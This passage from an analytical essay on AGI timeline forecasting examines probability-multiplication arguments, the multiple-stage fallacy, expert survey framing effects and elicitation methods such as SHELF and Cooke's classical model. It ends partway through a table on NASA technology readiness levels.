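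The speed-up from AI research was still the part of the model that new evidence was most likely to change. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, put 50% on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic then implied that AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times, which Lifland and colleagues calculated was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Before that, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put progress at roughly 65–75% of the scenario's pace on the measures it tracked. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore put the 1.7 into the model without being able to check whether the speed-up is likely to continue.

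## Multiplying the probabilities of required steps

The simulations by Lifland and his colleagues estimate how long each step will take. A forecaster can instead fix a date, list everything that has to happen by then, and multiply the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, did this with ten steps in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) and got a probability of 0.4%.

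They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest and used the contest's definition of AGI, which they call "transformative AGI": roughly, an AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is a much higher bar than Khoja's, because the AGI Score doesn't require a low price or any physical work. They give a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms will exist by 2043. Of the other nine steps, one is about how fast AGIs learn, three are about running costs, robots, and the supply of chips and power, and five are about events that could delay progress.

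The third column below shows each probability multiplied by all those above it. The last column shows what the final product would be if only that row's probability were raised by ten percentage points, to at most 100%.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product | Total with 10 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 0.47% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 0.50% |
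| Running costs below $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% | 0.65% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% | 0.47% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% | 0.49% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | 0.46% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | 0.46% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
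| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | **0.40%** | 0.42% |

"Derailment" means a delay beyond 2043, so the 70% chance of avoiding derailment by war includes cases where wars happen but don't delay AGI that long. The last five steps multiply to 38%, and without them the paper's total would still be only 1.1%. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts leave out many such interruptions by assuming the fastest feasible pace.

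### How far the total can move

No single step accounts for the low total. Even if low running costs were certain, the total would be only 2.5%. Making each of the ten steps ten percentage points more likely would give 2.3%, and halving each step's chance of failure would give 12%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a combined probability above 10% requires probabilities for the individual steps that feel unreasonably high. Their ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%, which would have to be 79% for a combined probability of 10%, or 93% for 50%. But what feels unreasonable depends on how finely the forecaster divides the problem. With five steps instead of ten, a geometric mean of 63% would give the same 10%.

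### The cost of running an AGI

The lowest factor, 16%, depends on an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think an early AGI might need from 10^16 to 10^25. They say software and hardware together would have to become at least 100,000 times more efficient to bring the price of an hour's work down to $25. If chips improve 100-fold, the AGI would have to run on a thousandth of the brain's computation.

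The paper drew a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was most sceptical of this factor. He argued that, by the same reasoning, matching the human visual system should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on a range of visual tasks. Another participant estimated that allowing for uncertainty about the brain figure would by itself double or triple the probability.

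Self-driving cars are a useful test of the paper's estimate. If driving takes 1% of a human brain, the estimate implies that it needs at least 10^18 operations per second, but the cars run on about 10^14. Sanders answered that a similarly wide range for driving would have included 10^14 at its low end, and that the cars had taken over a decade to develop and still coped badly with unfamiliar places. But he conceded that the paper should have modelled how quickly the computation needed for AGI will fall.

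Costs have since fallen, which supports the critics. Khoja and Hiscott point to large yearly drops in the price of a given level of AI performance. However, lower prices for tasks AI can already do are only indirect evidence about the price of tasks it can't do yet. The 16% estimate is probably too low, but raising it to 50% would bring the total to only 1.2%.

### Why each probability has to be conditional

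Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast and a 70% chance that it will be slow. Each of five required steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 41% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 1.2%. But if the first step succeeds, progress is probably fast, so the second step's chance rises to 66%. The next three have chances of 83%, 88% and 90%, and the correct total is 18%.

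So the forecaster should give the fifth step 90%, although she would give it 41% if asked about it on its own. This is hard because she has to imagine a world she considers unlikely and work out what else would be different there. In the paper, anyone judging the risk of war has to picture a world in which the first five steps are on course to succeed, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider about 1% likely.

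Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for the dependence between steps. Their 46% for chips and power assumes that progress towards AGI has already attracted enormous investment, and they say their unconditional figure would be much lower. They also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation to reflect a world on the way to AGI.

The estimates may still not fully account for the earlier steps having succeeded. One critic in the forum discussion argued that a 30% chance of derailment by war is reasonable while chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, but not in a world that has already expanded production massively. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might be too closely tied to where factories are today.

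The same critic asked when the derailments are supposed to happen. If the first five steps succeed by 2043, they will most likely succeed only shortly before then, leaving few years for a later war or pandemic to interfere. Sanders explained that the derailments come earlier, in a world that would otherwise have reached AGI on time. This interpretation makes the multiplication valid, but it's hard to apply consistently. The critic noted that the paper's reasons for some of these risks, such as engineered pandemics, assume that AGI already exists.

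Using the same evidence for several steps is another sign of trouble. The paper cites the slow arrival of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt both that the algorithms will exist and that AGIs will learn quickly. Christiano objected that missing algorithms would explain the delay, so it is little evidence of how fast an AI with good algorithms would learn. Sanders defended the 40% estimate for fast learning on other grounds. He argued that a program can practise Go quickly because a computer can simulate the game and score the result, but learning to teach children to swim requires real lessons. He also said this step depends on when AGI arrives, since an AGI invented in 2038 would have only a few years to learn nearly every human job.

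### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several commenters thought the paper made a mistake that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver's article had six stages, so a total of 2% implies an average of about 52% per stage.

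Yudkowsky identifies three errors that can produce such a number. Forecasters don't condition the later stages on success in the earlier ones, they leave out other ways of reaching the outcome, and they avoid probabilities close to one. The last error is easy to make because careful people have learned to distrust extreme confidence. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That requires about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and either figure might have sounded overconfident without the market. According to the entry, a motivated sceptic will also be tempted to list more stages.

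One surprising nomination is weak evidence that the method is biased, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and the March 2016 markets reflected months of results that Silver lacked. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, who first responded to Yudkowsky in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), argued in the forum discussion that calling the method a fallacy was premature. Yudkowsky had relied on two examples, and one of them, Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics will work, can't be checked for a long time. Kaufman also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply steps to predict how many visitors will become customers, and that this works much better than guessing the final rate. Those businesses can measure how many people complete each step, but no such measurements exist for the steps to AGI. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with 75% confidence, that multiplying stages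 gives systematically low answers.

The third error doesn't seem to explain the paper's result very well. Sanders says the paper also gives a 41% chance of transformative AGI by 2100. If that figure comes from the same ten steps, their probabilities average about 91%, so he and Allyn-Feuer were willing to use high probabilities when they allowed more time.

### Steps that can make up for each other

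Christiano's most important objection is that the steps aren't all required, and better conditioning wouldn't answer it. Suppose AGI becomes affordable once costs fall 100,000-fold, and a forecaster expects chips and algorithms to contribute equally. If each has an independent 50% chance of meeting its half of the target, the chance that both do is 25%. But if each is as likely to beat its target by any given factor as to miss it by that factor, the combined saving has a 50% chance of being large enough, because a big gain in one can make up for a small shortfall in the other. The 25% is correct as the chance that both meet their targets, but AGI doesn't require that.

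The 16% already combines savings from software and hardware, and Christiano withdrew part of his criticism when he noticed this. The objection still applies to other steps, because a more capable AI could work with worse robots, and more efficient algorithms would need fewer chips. Sanders replied that existing robot bodies aren't good enough even when a human controls them. He said many people would willingly operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, but hardly anyone hires them to do it. This is quite good evidence that robots were an obstacle in 2023, though it doesn't show how good they have to become.

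When another commenter said that some steps weren't necessary, Sanders answered that removing a step means being 100% confident that it will happen. That's true only if AGI needs the step. AGIs might not have to learn faster than humans, because a company can copy what one AGI learns to all the others. If there's a 50% chance that AGI can do without this step when it fails, the factor should be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, rather than 40%. The same correction raises the factor for chips and power from 46% to 73%. Together with a 50% chance of low running costs, these changes bring the total to about 3.5%.

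The list also contains five ways for progress to be derailed and none for it to be rescued. The critic who raised the timing problem suggested adding three "rerailments", such as an international race to build AGI, with a 5% chance each. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%, and the new total is

$$0.99 \times 0.14 + 0.01 \times 0.38 \approx 14.2\%.$$

Sanders agreed that including such scenarios was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers. But nearly all of the 14.2% comes from three invented probabilities. If each were 1%, the total would be about 3%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this opposite error, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. For example, if there are ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65%.

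### When a low product is right

Multiplication is still a valid method. If an outcome really needs ten uncertain things, its probability is low, and a forecaster who leaves out a necessary step in effect gives it a probability of 100%. Someone who guesses a date for AGI without making a list can easily forget about power stations or a war over Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their result is much lower than their intuition suggests, and breaking a forecast into steps is supposed to be able to change a person's mind in this way.

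Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much AI will speed up its own development. Christiano thinks that automating research would radically shorten the time to AGI, which would make almost every later step more likely at once. Sanders expects a smaller effect. In a simple economic model where research depends equally on labour and capital, four times as much labour only doubles the output, and AIs would still have to wait for experiments and factories. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic 1.7 times. That is close to Sanders's doubling, well before AI has reached the human level and human cost he was discussing. Their estimate is a good reason to raise the conditional probabilities, though more for algorithms than for robots and power plants.

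### Checking a chain of steps

A reader can test whether a step is necessary by asking whether the outcome could still happen if the step failed. Not all of Khoja and Hiscott's gaps are necessary, since a model could reach Khoja's threshold without closing the gap in hallucinations. Multiplying by the probability that this gap closes would make the forecast slightly too low.

A forecaster can look for other routes to a capability by asking what people would do if the planned one were blocked. For long-term memory, companies might use a system that saves and searches notes. The step should then be "the model can remember", with a probability that combines those of the different methods. Asking this also helps the forecaster find steps to merge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's first three steps together imply a 3.8% chance that, by 2043, AGI can learn fast enough and do an hour of human work for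 under $25. Readers can judge directly whether that figure is believable.

Forecasters also need to compare the product with a direct estimate of the overall probability. If the two are far apart, as they were for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, at least one must be badly wrong, but the comparison can't show which. Estimating the probability for other dates can help find the mistake. Sanders guessed, without much thought, that the chance by 2053 might be 3%, about seven times the figure for 2043. Anyone who finds that increase too large for ten years should ask which steps become so much easier in that decade, and whether some of them could become easier sooner.

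## Surveys and experiments on how experts give probabilities

All these methods need numbers that someone has to estimate, such as Lifland's six months for feedback loops or Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 16% for running costs. Researchers can test how stable such estimates are by asking people the same question in different ways.

### Two forms of one question

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the longest-running survey of AI researchers, which the project has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 edition, whose 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues. The survey's main question about dates is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge feasibility, not adoption, and assume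 that science continues without major disruption.

A random half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and say in how many years the milestone will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get fixed years and say how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second, although both forms give three points on an arrival distribution and should produce roughly the same curve. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

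Adamczewski lists the raw answers. The table gives the median answer to each question, including a similar set about automating all occupations.

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
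| Probability within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The median researcher asked to name a year for all tasks thought there was a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median researcher asked about the next 20 years put the chance at 30%. At least one of these groups must be wrong, but it's hard to say which. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) called it ambiguous which form of the question had been more accurate in the 2016 survey, and the milestone still hasn't been reached, so we can't yet check.

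Khoja's forecast pairs round percentages with the ends of calendar years, so a reader can't tell whether he chose the percentages or the years first. If he chose the percentages first, and if starting from years would have doubled his waiting time as it did in the survey, his median would have been early 2032 instead of the end of 2028. Nobody has asked him both ways, and a factor of two may well be too large for someone who has studied the question closely.

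### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of the event matters even more. When Grace and her colleagues combined the two forms in the 2023 survey, the forecast reached a 50% chance by 2047 for machines doing all tasks, but only by 2116 for all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The first survey had the same problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations.

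Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before respondents estimate when all occupations will be automated, they do the same for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of a job that will be among the last to be automated. This directs their attention to the hardest case, while the question about tasks doesn't. If this is the explanation, a gap checklist probably has a similar effect, because it also makes forecasters think about the hardest remaining ability before giving a date. A survey could test this by having some respondents name the hardest task first.

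Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that progress in a straight line gives a third estimate, a median of 19 years to human level, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations. The first two figures are fairly close, but a straight line has the same weakness here as it does with AGI Scores, because the last part of the distance may be the hardest.

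Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the newest edition of the survey, published in September 2026, which puts the 50% date at 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from 2,052 people, of whom 1,580 remained after they removed those invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey samples from.

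The respondents gave these answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 came out. The survey's answers have shifted with recent events. The date for all tasks moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then 13 years earlier in the year ChatGPT came out. The same question today would probably get an earlier answer than 2042.

A small poll from October 2026 suggests that researchers' opinions about missing capabilities are only loosely connected to their opinions about dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes answers that 103 researchers gave to the news site Cybernews. About 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% said it already exists or will come within five years, so at least 18% said both. The sample is too small to give the dates much weight, but the overlap suggests that someone can accept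 Khoja and Hiscott's classes and still expect AGI earlier or later than they do.

### A panel that forecasts its own opinion

LEAP's median date of 2050 is conditional on more than half of its panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that panelists first gave the probability of this happening, and the experts' median was 80%. They then gave a date on the assumption that it happens, and the experts' medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, with a median date of 2047.

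Leaving out the condition makes the forecast look earlier than it is. Multiplying the conditional chances by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians of separate answers needn't come from the same person. The event being forecast is also a change of opinion among the panelists, who could take years to agree about a system that already meets the definition.

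The institute has used this device before, and it caused a misunderstanding. An earlier question described scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later pick each as the best match. The institute then wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the "rapid" scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) quotes this statement and disputes it, as does titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, on the same grounds. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone will agree would answer 23%, but so would one who is certain that rapid progress won't happen and expects 23% of her colleagues to be easily impressed. The institute has since changed its wording. A commenter on titotal's post added that even the slowest scenario seemed to assume a lot of progress.

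### What the analysis adds to the answers

The combined result of the AI Impacts survey depends heavily on whether the analysis takes the mean or the median of the respondents' probabilities, and on whether it combines the questions about tasks and occupations. The choice of fitted curve hardly affects the result. Adamczewski prefers to take the median and combine the questions.

| 2023 survey | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
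|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation of the occupations date gives 2110 rather than the published 2116. The same survey answers support a headline date of either 2047 or 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and rates the case for combining the questions as moderate. His stronger argument for a combined figure is that, of seven academic articles that cited one of these dates, six gave only the earlier date, the one for tasks.

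He is most confident that analysts should show how much the respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. For all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many answers are close to zero and many are close to 100%, with few in between, so the average is far from most respondents' answers.

Such extreme answers are also hard to average. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%, even though that estimate is ten times lower. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method uses the information better if the person who says 0.1% has good reasons, but worse if he is overconfident.

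*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. If "variation" means variance, the standard deviation of the panel's combined forecast is about 1.4 times a typical member's. One expert's range, such as Khoja's, is therefore likely to leave out a good deal of the range of informed opinion.

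### Gaps missing from the list

Surveys show that wording affects the answers people give, but they reveal little about how a checklist affects the person using it. Psychologists have studied this with simpler lists. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw the diagram without three of the named branches, so they should have assigned those branches' failures to "all other problems".

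When people saw the full diagram of reasons a car might not start, they put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". When the researchers removed the starting system, the ignition and vandalism from the diagram, that share should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14.0%. When they instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, it should have risen to 61.1%, but it rose only to 22.7%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

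This error makes a gap forecast too early. A forecaster who works from an incomplete list is likely to give too little time or probability to whatever is missing, even when the list has an entry for everything else. Lifland's "other gaps" entry had a median of 5.5 months. The groups with shortened diagrams gave the last branch about a third of the probability it should have had. If Lifland's entry were too low by the same proportion, correcting it would add 11 months to his total at the 2024 pace. But unlike with the car diagram, where the researchers knew what they had removed, nobody knows whether Lifland's list leaves out anything important.

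The error affects Khoja's forecast differently. He forecasts when AI will reach a score on a fixed checklist, so an ability that isn't on the checklist can't delay that event. But it can delay an AI that does what most people expect of AGI, and readers who treat the two events as the same will expect that AI too early.

### Splitting an event into cases

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives a more general account of why descriptions matter. In their theory, people don't assign probabilities to events but to descriptions of events. Each description has a degree of support $s$, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

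$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

People tend to give an event a higher total probability when it is split into cases, because the split reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

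The effect on a forecast depends on which outcome the forecaster splits into parts. Suppose she gives arrival by 2030 a support of 6 and no arrival a support of 4, so she says 60%. Someone then asks her to consider separately four ways AGI could fail to arrive by then: memory stays unsolved, a war interrupts chip supplies, governments impose a pause, or something else goes wrong. If their combined support is 6, her probability falls to 50%, although she has learned nothing new. A list of capability gaps is mostly a list of ways to fail, so splitting it more finely should move the forecast later, while listing many possible routes to AGI would move it earlier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's five derailments and their critic's three "rerailments" are examples of these opposite effects.

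Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that splitting a category into named examples can lower its judged probability when the examples are unusual, probably because people then think of those examples instead of the common ones. A forecaster who fills a list with far-fetched obstacles might therefore make failure seem less likely.

Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people, including professional decision analysts, tend to shift their probabilities towards an even split across the categories they are shown. A form with separate boxes for 2027, 2028, 2029 and "later" will therefore probably get earlier AGI forecasts than one with boxes for "before 2030" and for each of the next five decades.

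### Many likely steps in a row

Bar-Hillel's *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) reports an experiment in which participants chose which of two events to bet on. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. These odds happen to match the earlier example of seven gaps that each have a 90% chance of closing. Most participants preferred the seven draws, although these had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. When the alternative was to draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red, most preferred the single draw, although the seven tries had a 52% chance of winning.

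The usual explanation, from Tversky and Kahneman, is that people start from the probability of a single step and adjust too little for the number of steps. Someone who thinks each gap on a list will very likely close will therefore tend to overestimate the probability that they all close, if they state it without calculating it. Khoja may have done something like this, as his article gives no calculation.

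Forecasters who do multiply the probabilities can make the opposite error, the multiple-stage fallacy, and arrive at an estimate that is too low. Whether multiplying is safer than not multiplying depends on how closely the missing capabilities are connected. The marble experiment didn't test this because its draws were independent.

### Splitting a task before estimating its duration

Kruger and Evans, in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), asked people how long everyday tasks would take, including holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. Participants who first listed the parts of a task gave longer estimates, which reduced the usual tendency to underestimate. The effect was stronger for tasks with many parts.

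Forsyth and Burt, in *Allocating Time to Future Tasks* (2008), compared the time people set aside for a whole task with the total they set aside for its parts. The total for the parts was larger in all three experiments. Forsyth and Burt suspected that people might be rounding each part up, so in the last experiment participants marked times on a line instead of writing numbers, but the total was still larger.

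A forecaster who adds up the time needed to close each gap should therefore get a later date than one who guesses the total, and for ordinary tasks the later date is usually closer to the truth. It's less clear that this holds for AI, because people underestimate how long work will take mostly when the work is their own. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) found that observers who predicted when someone else would finish tended to overestimate how long it would take. The leaders of AI companies are predicting their own work, while Khoja and the AI 2027 forecasters are observers. Listing the parts might correct the leaders' dates but make the observers' dates too late.

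### Ranges that are too narrow

People who give a range for an unknown quantity usually make it too narrow. In experiments published in 1982, Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have contained the answer 98% of the time, but more than 40% of the answers fell outside them. A new group, given feedback and an explanation of the problem, still missed about a fifth. Experts also do this in their own fields. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected over 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from senior finance executives. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

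The experiment most like a technology forecast is one by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1995), because it asked for dates. Students gave the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13% finished by the first date, 19% by the second and 45% by the third. The students' dates were too close together and much too early.

Overconfident forecasts give too little probability to both very early and very late dates, but their medians aren't necessarily too early or too late. Suppose Khoja's 80% intervals contained the truth only half the time, which would still be better than the finance executives did. The lognormal fitted to his two dates would then have to be about 1.9 times as wide on a log scale. With the median unchanged, his 80% quantile would move from the end of 2030 to late 2033, and his 10% quantile from May 2027 to August 2026.

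Changing how a question is asked can reduce overconfidence. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people give wider and better ranges when they consider the low and high ends separately, because they look for different evidence for each. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 2010), epidemiologists and ecologists gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, then said how confident they were that the range contained the truth. After adjustment to a common confidence level of 80%, the ranges contained the truth about 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than in most earlier studies.

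### Structured interviews and panels

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is one of several elicitation procedures that combine such findings. A trained facilitator works with a small group of experts, who read the same summary of the evidence and privately give limits, a median and other quantiles. They then see each other's probability curves, argue about the differences, and agree on a curve that represents what a rational observer might believe after hearing the whole discussion. The discussion can uncover a misread definition or a fact that only one expert knew, but a confident speaker may also have too much influence. There is little direct evidence that SHELF improves accuracy, partly because organisations mostly use it for quantities that nobody measures soon afterwards.

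Cooke's classical model doesn't require agreement. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the quantity of interest and also for a set of test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Experts who do well on the test questions get more weight. A well-calibrated expert should have 5% of the true answers below her lowest quantile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her highest. If $p_i$ are these expected shares, $s_i$ the shares that actually occur and $N$ the number of questions, the analyst calculates

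$$2N \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and finds how often a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is her calibration score.

With 20 test questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An expert whose ranges contain only half of the answers, with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, scores about 0.00014. An expert's final weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, but the second expert would have practically no influence however narrow her ranges were.

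There is better evidence for this model, which weights experts by their answers to test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 professional studies. They set the weights using most of the test questions and checked the result on the rest, because the true value of the main quantity was rarely available. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy with narrowness. The weighted ranges were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated, so the advantage depends on how much a user values a narrow range.

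The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is easier to run remotely. Experts answer alone, see the group's anonymous answers, discuss the reasons, and revise in private. The facilitator then averages the revised answers. Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested it with 76 people in eight groups who forecast 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. When checked against the outcomes, the group averages almost always did better than individual participants' answers, and the discussion improved both.

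All of these results depend on questions whose answers can be checked. The reef forecasts could be checked fairly soon, and the general-knowledge questions already had answers. Cooke's method could be applied to AGI by using next year's benchmark scores as test questions, but an expert who predicts those scores well might still be poor at judging when an unsolved research problem will be solved. Later evidence on LEAP's short-range forecasts is relevant to this use of the method. Expecting these procedures to produce better AGI dates is therefore an extrapolation. Their consistency checks don't have this limitation, because a forecaster who gives two incompatible answers has made a mistake whatever the true date is.

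### An interview about continual learning

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an interviewer wants three quantiles from a researcher for the date when continual learning is solved. "Solved" is too vague to check, so they first define it as a company publicly releasing a model that gets at least six of the ten points for memory storage in the AGI Score. They decide that notes the model saves and searches count as an external tool, and that the researcher's dates should allow for wars and pauses. She thinks the problem is practically certain to be solved eventually, so they don't need a separate probability for "never".

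Before the expert gives any numbers, the interviewer asks her why a model might pass the test early and why it might pass late. Then he asks for the ends of her range, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. She says she wouldn't believe a date before the end of 2027 or after 2036. He asks her to imagine that it is 2040 and no model has passed, and to explain why. She suggests that saved notes may have turned out good enough for customers, leaving companies little reason to build anything better, and that models that keep changing after release may be too hard to test for safety. She then moves the late end of her range to 2045.

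The interviewer finds the expert's median by offering her a choice between two bets for the same prize. One wins if a coin lands heads, and the other wins if the event happens by a given date. She prefers the coin when the date is the end of 2029 and the event when it is the end of 2032. She is indifferent at the end of 2030, so that is her median. To find her 10% quantile, he replaces the coin with drawing a red ball from a bag of ten balls, only one of which is red, and she is indifferent at mid-2028. With nine red balls in the bag, she is indifferent at the end of 2038, which is her 90% quantile.

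Next he gives her a date, the end of 2034, and asks how likely the event is by then. She says 65%, but a lognormal curve through her median and 90% quantile gives 79%, so her answers differ in the same way as those of the two groups AI Impacts compared. He shows her both numbers without suggesting which is right. She then changes her probability to 75% and her quantiles to mid-2028, mid-2031 and the end of 2040. A curve through the last two quantiles now gives 74% by the end of 2034 and puts the 10% quantile in June 2028, so her answers fit together.

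Finally, he tells her that her curve implies an 18% chance that the event happens by the end of 2028, a figure he hasn't asked her for. A model can't score above 95% without those six points, so her chance of AGI by Khoja's definition can't be higher than 18% by then, while his is 50%. If 18% seems too low to her, they go back to the quantiles. If she stands by it, her view on memory is enough to make her disagree with Khoja's forecast, whatever she thinks of the other gaps.

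## How long-range forecasts of other technologies turned out

Careful interviews can make an expert's dates more consistent, but they can't show how often dates for an unfinished technology turn out to be right. The closest evidence comes from forecasts whose dates have passed, on spacecraft, energy technologies, inventions and political change. Forecasters call it taking the outside view when they base a forecast on how often similar things happened in the past, without using the details of the present case.

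### Readiness levels and late spacecraft

NASA introduced its technology readiness levels in the 1980s to describe how close a technology is to working on a real mission. Engineers assign one of nine levels based on what the technology has done in tests. A level is similar to the score for current systems in a gap forecast, and neither measures how long the remaining work will take. An analyst who wants a schedule has to find out how past projects went when they started at the same level.

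Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, did this for 28 NASA programmes. They compared how long each programme was supposed to take with how long it took:

$$\text{slippage} = \frac{\text{final duration} - \text{planned duration}}{\text{planned duration}}.$$

A spacecraft's parts are at different levels, so each programme's level is an average weighted by the cost of each part. Dubos and colleagues rounded this average down, reasoning that the least mature parts cause most of the delay. The table's last column comes from a curve they fitted to the worst programme at each level. Their data covers only levels 4 to 8.

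| Level | What engineers have shown | Average slippage | Worst case (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles hold | – | – |
| 2 | There is a concept or application | – | – |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the concept | – | – |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | A component works in a realistic environment | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | A prototype works in a realistic environment | 20% | 67% |
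| 7 | A prototype works in space | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | 7% | 21% |
| 9 | The system has flown a successful mission | – | – |

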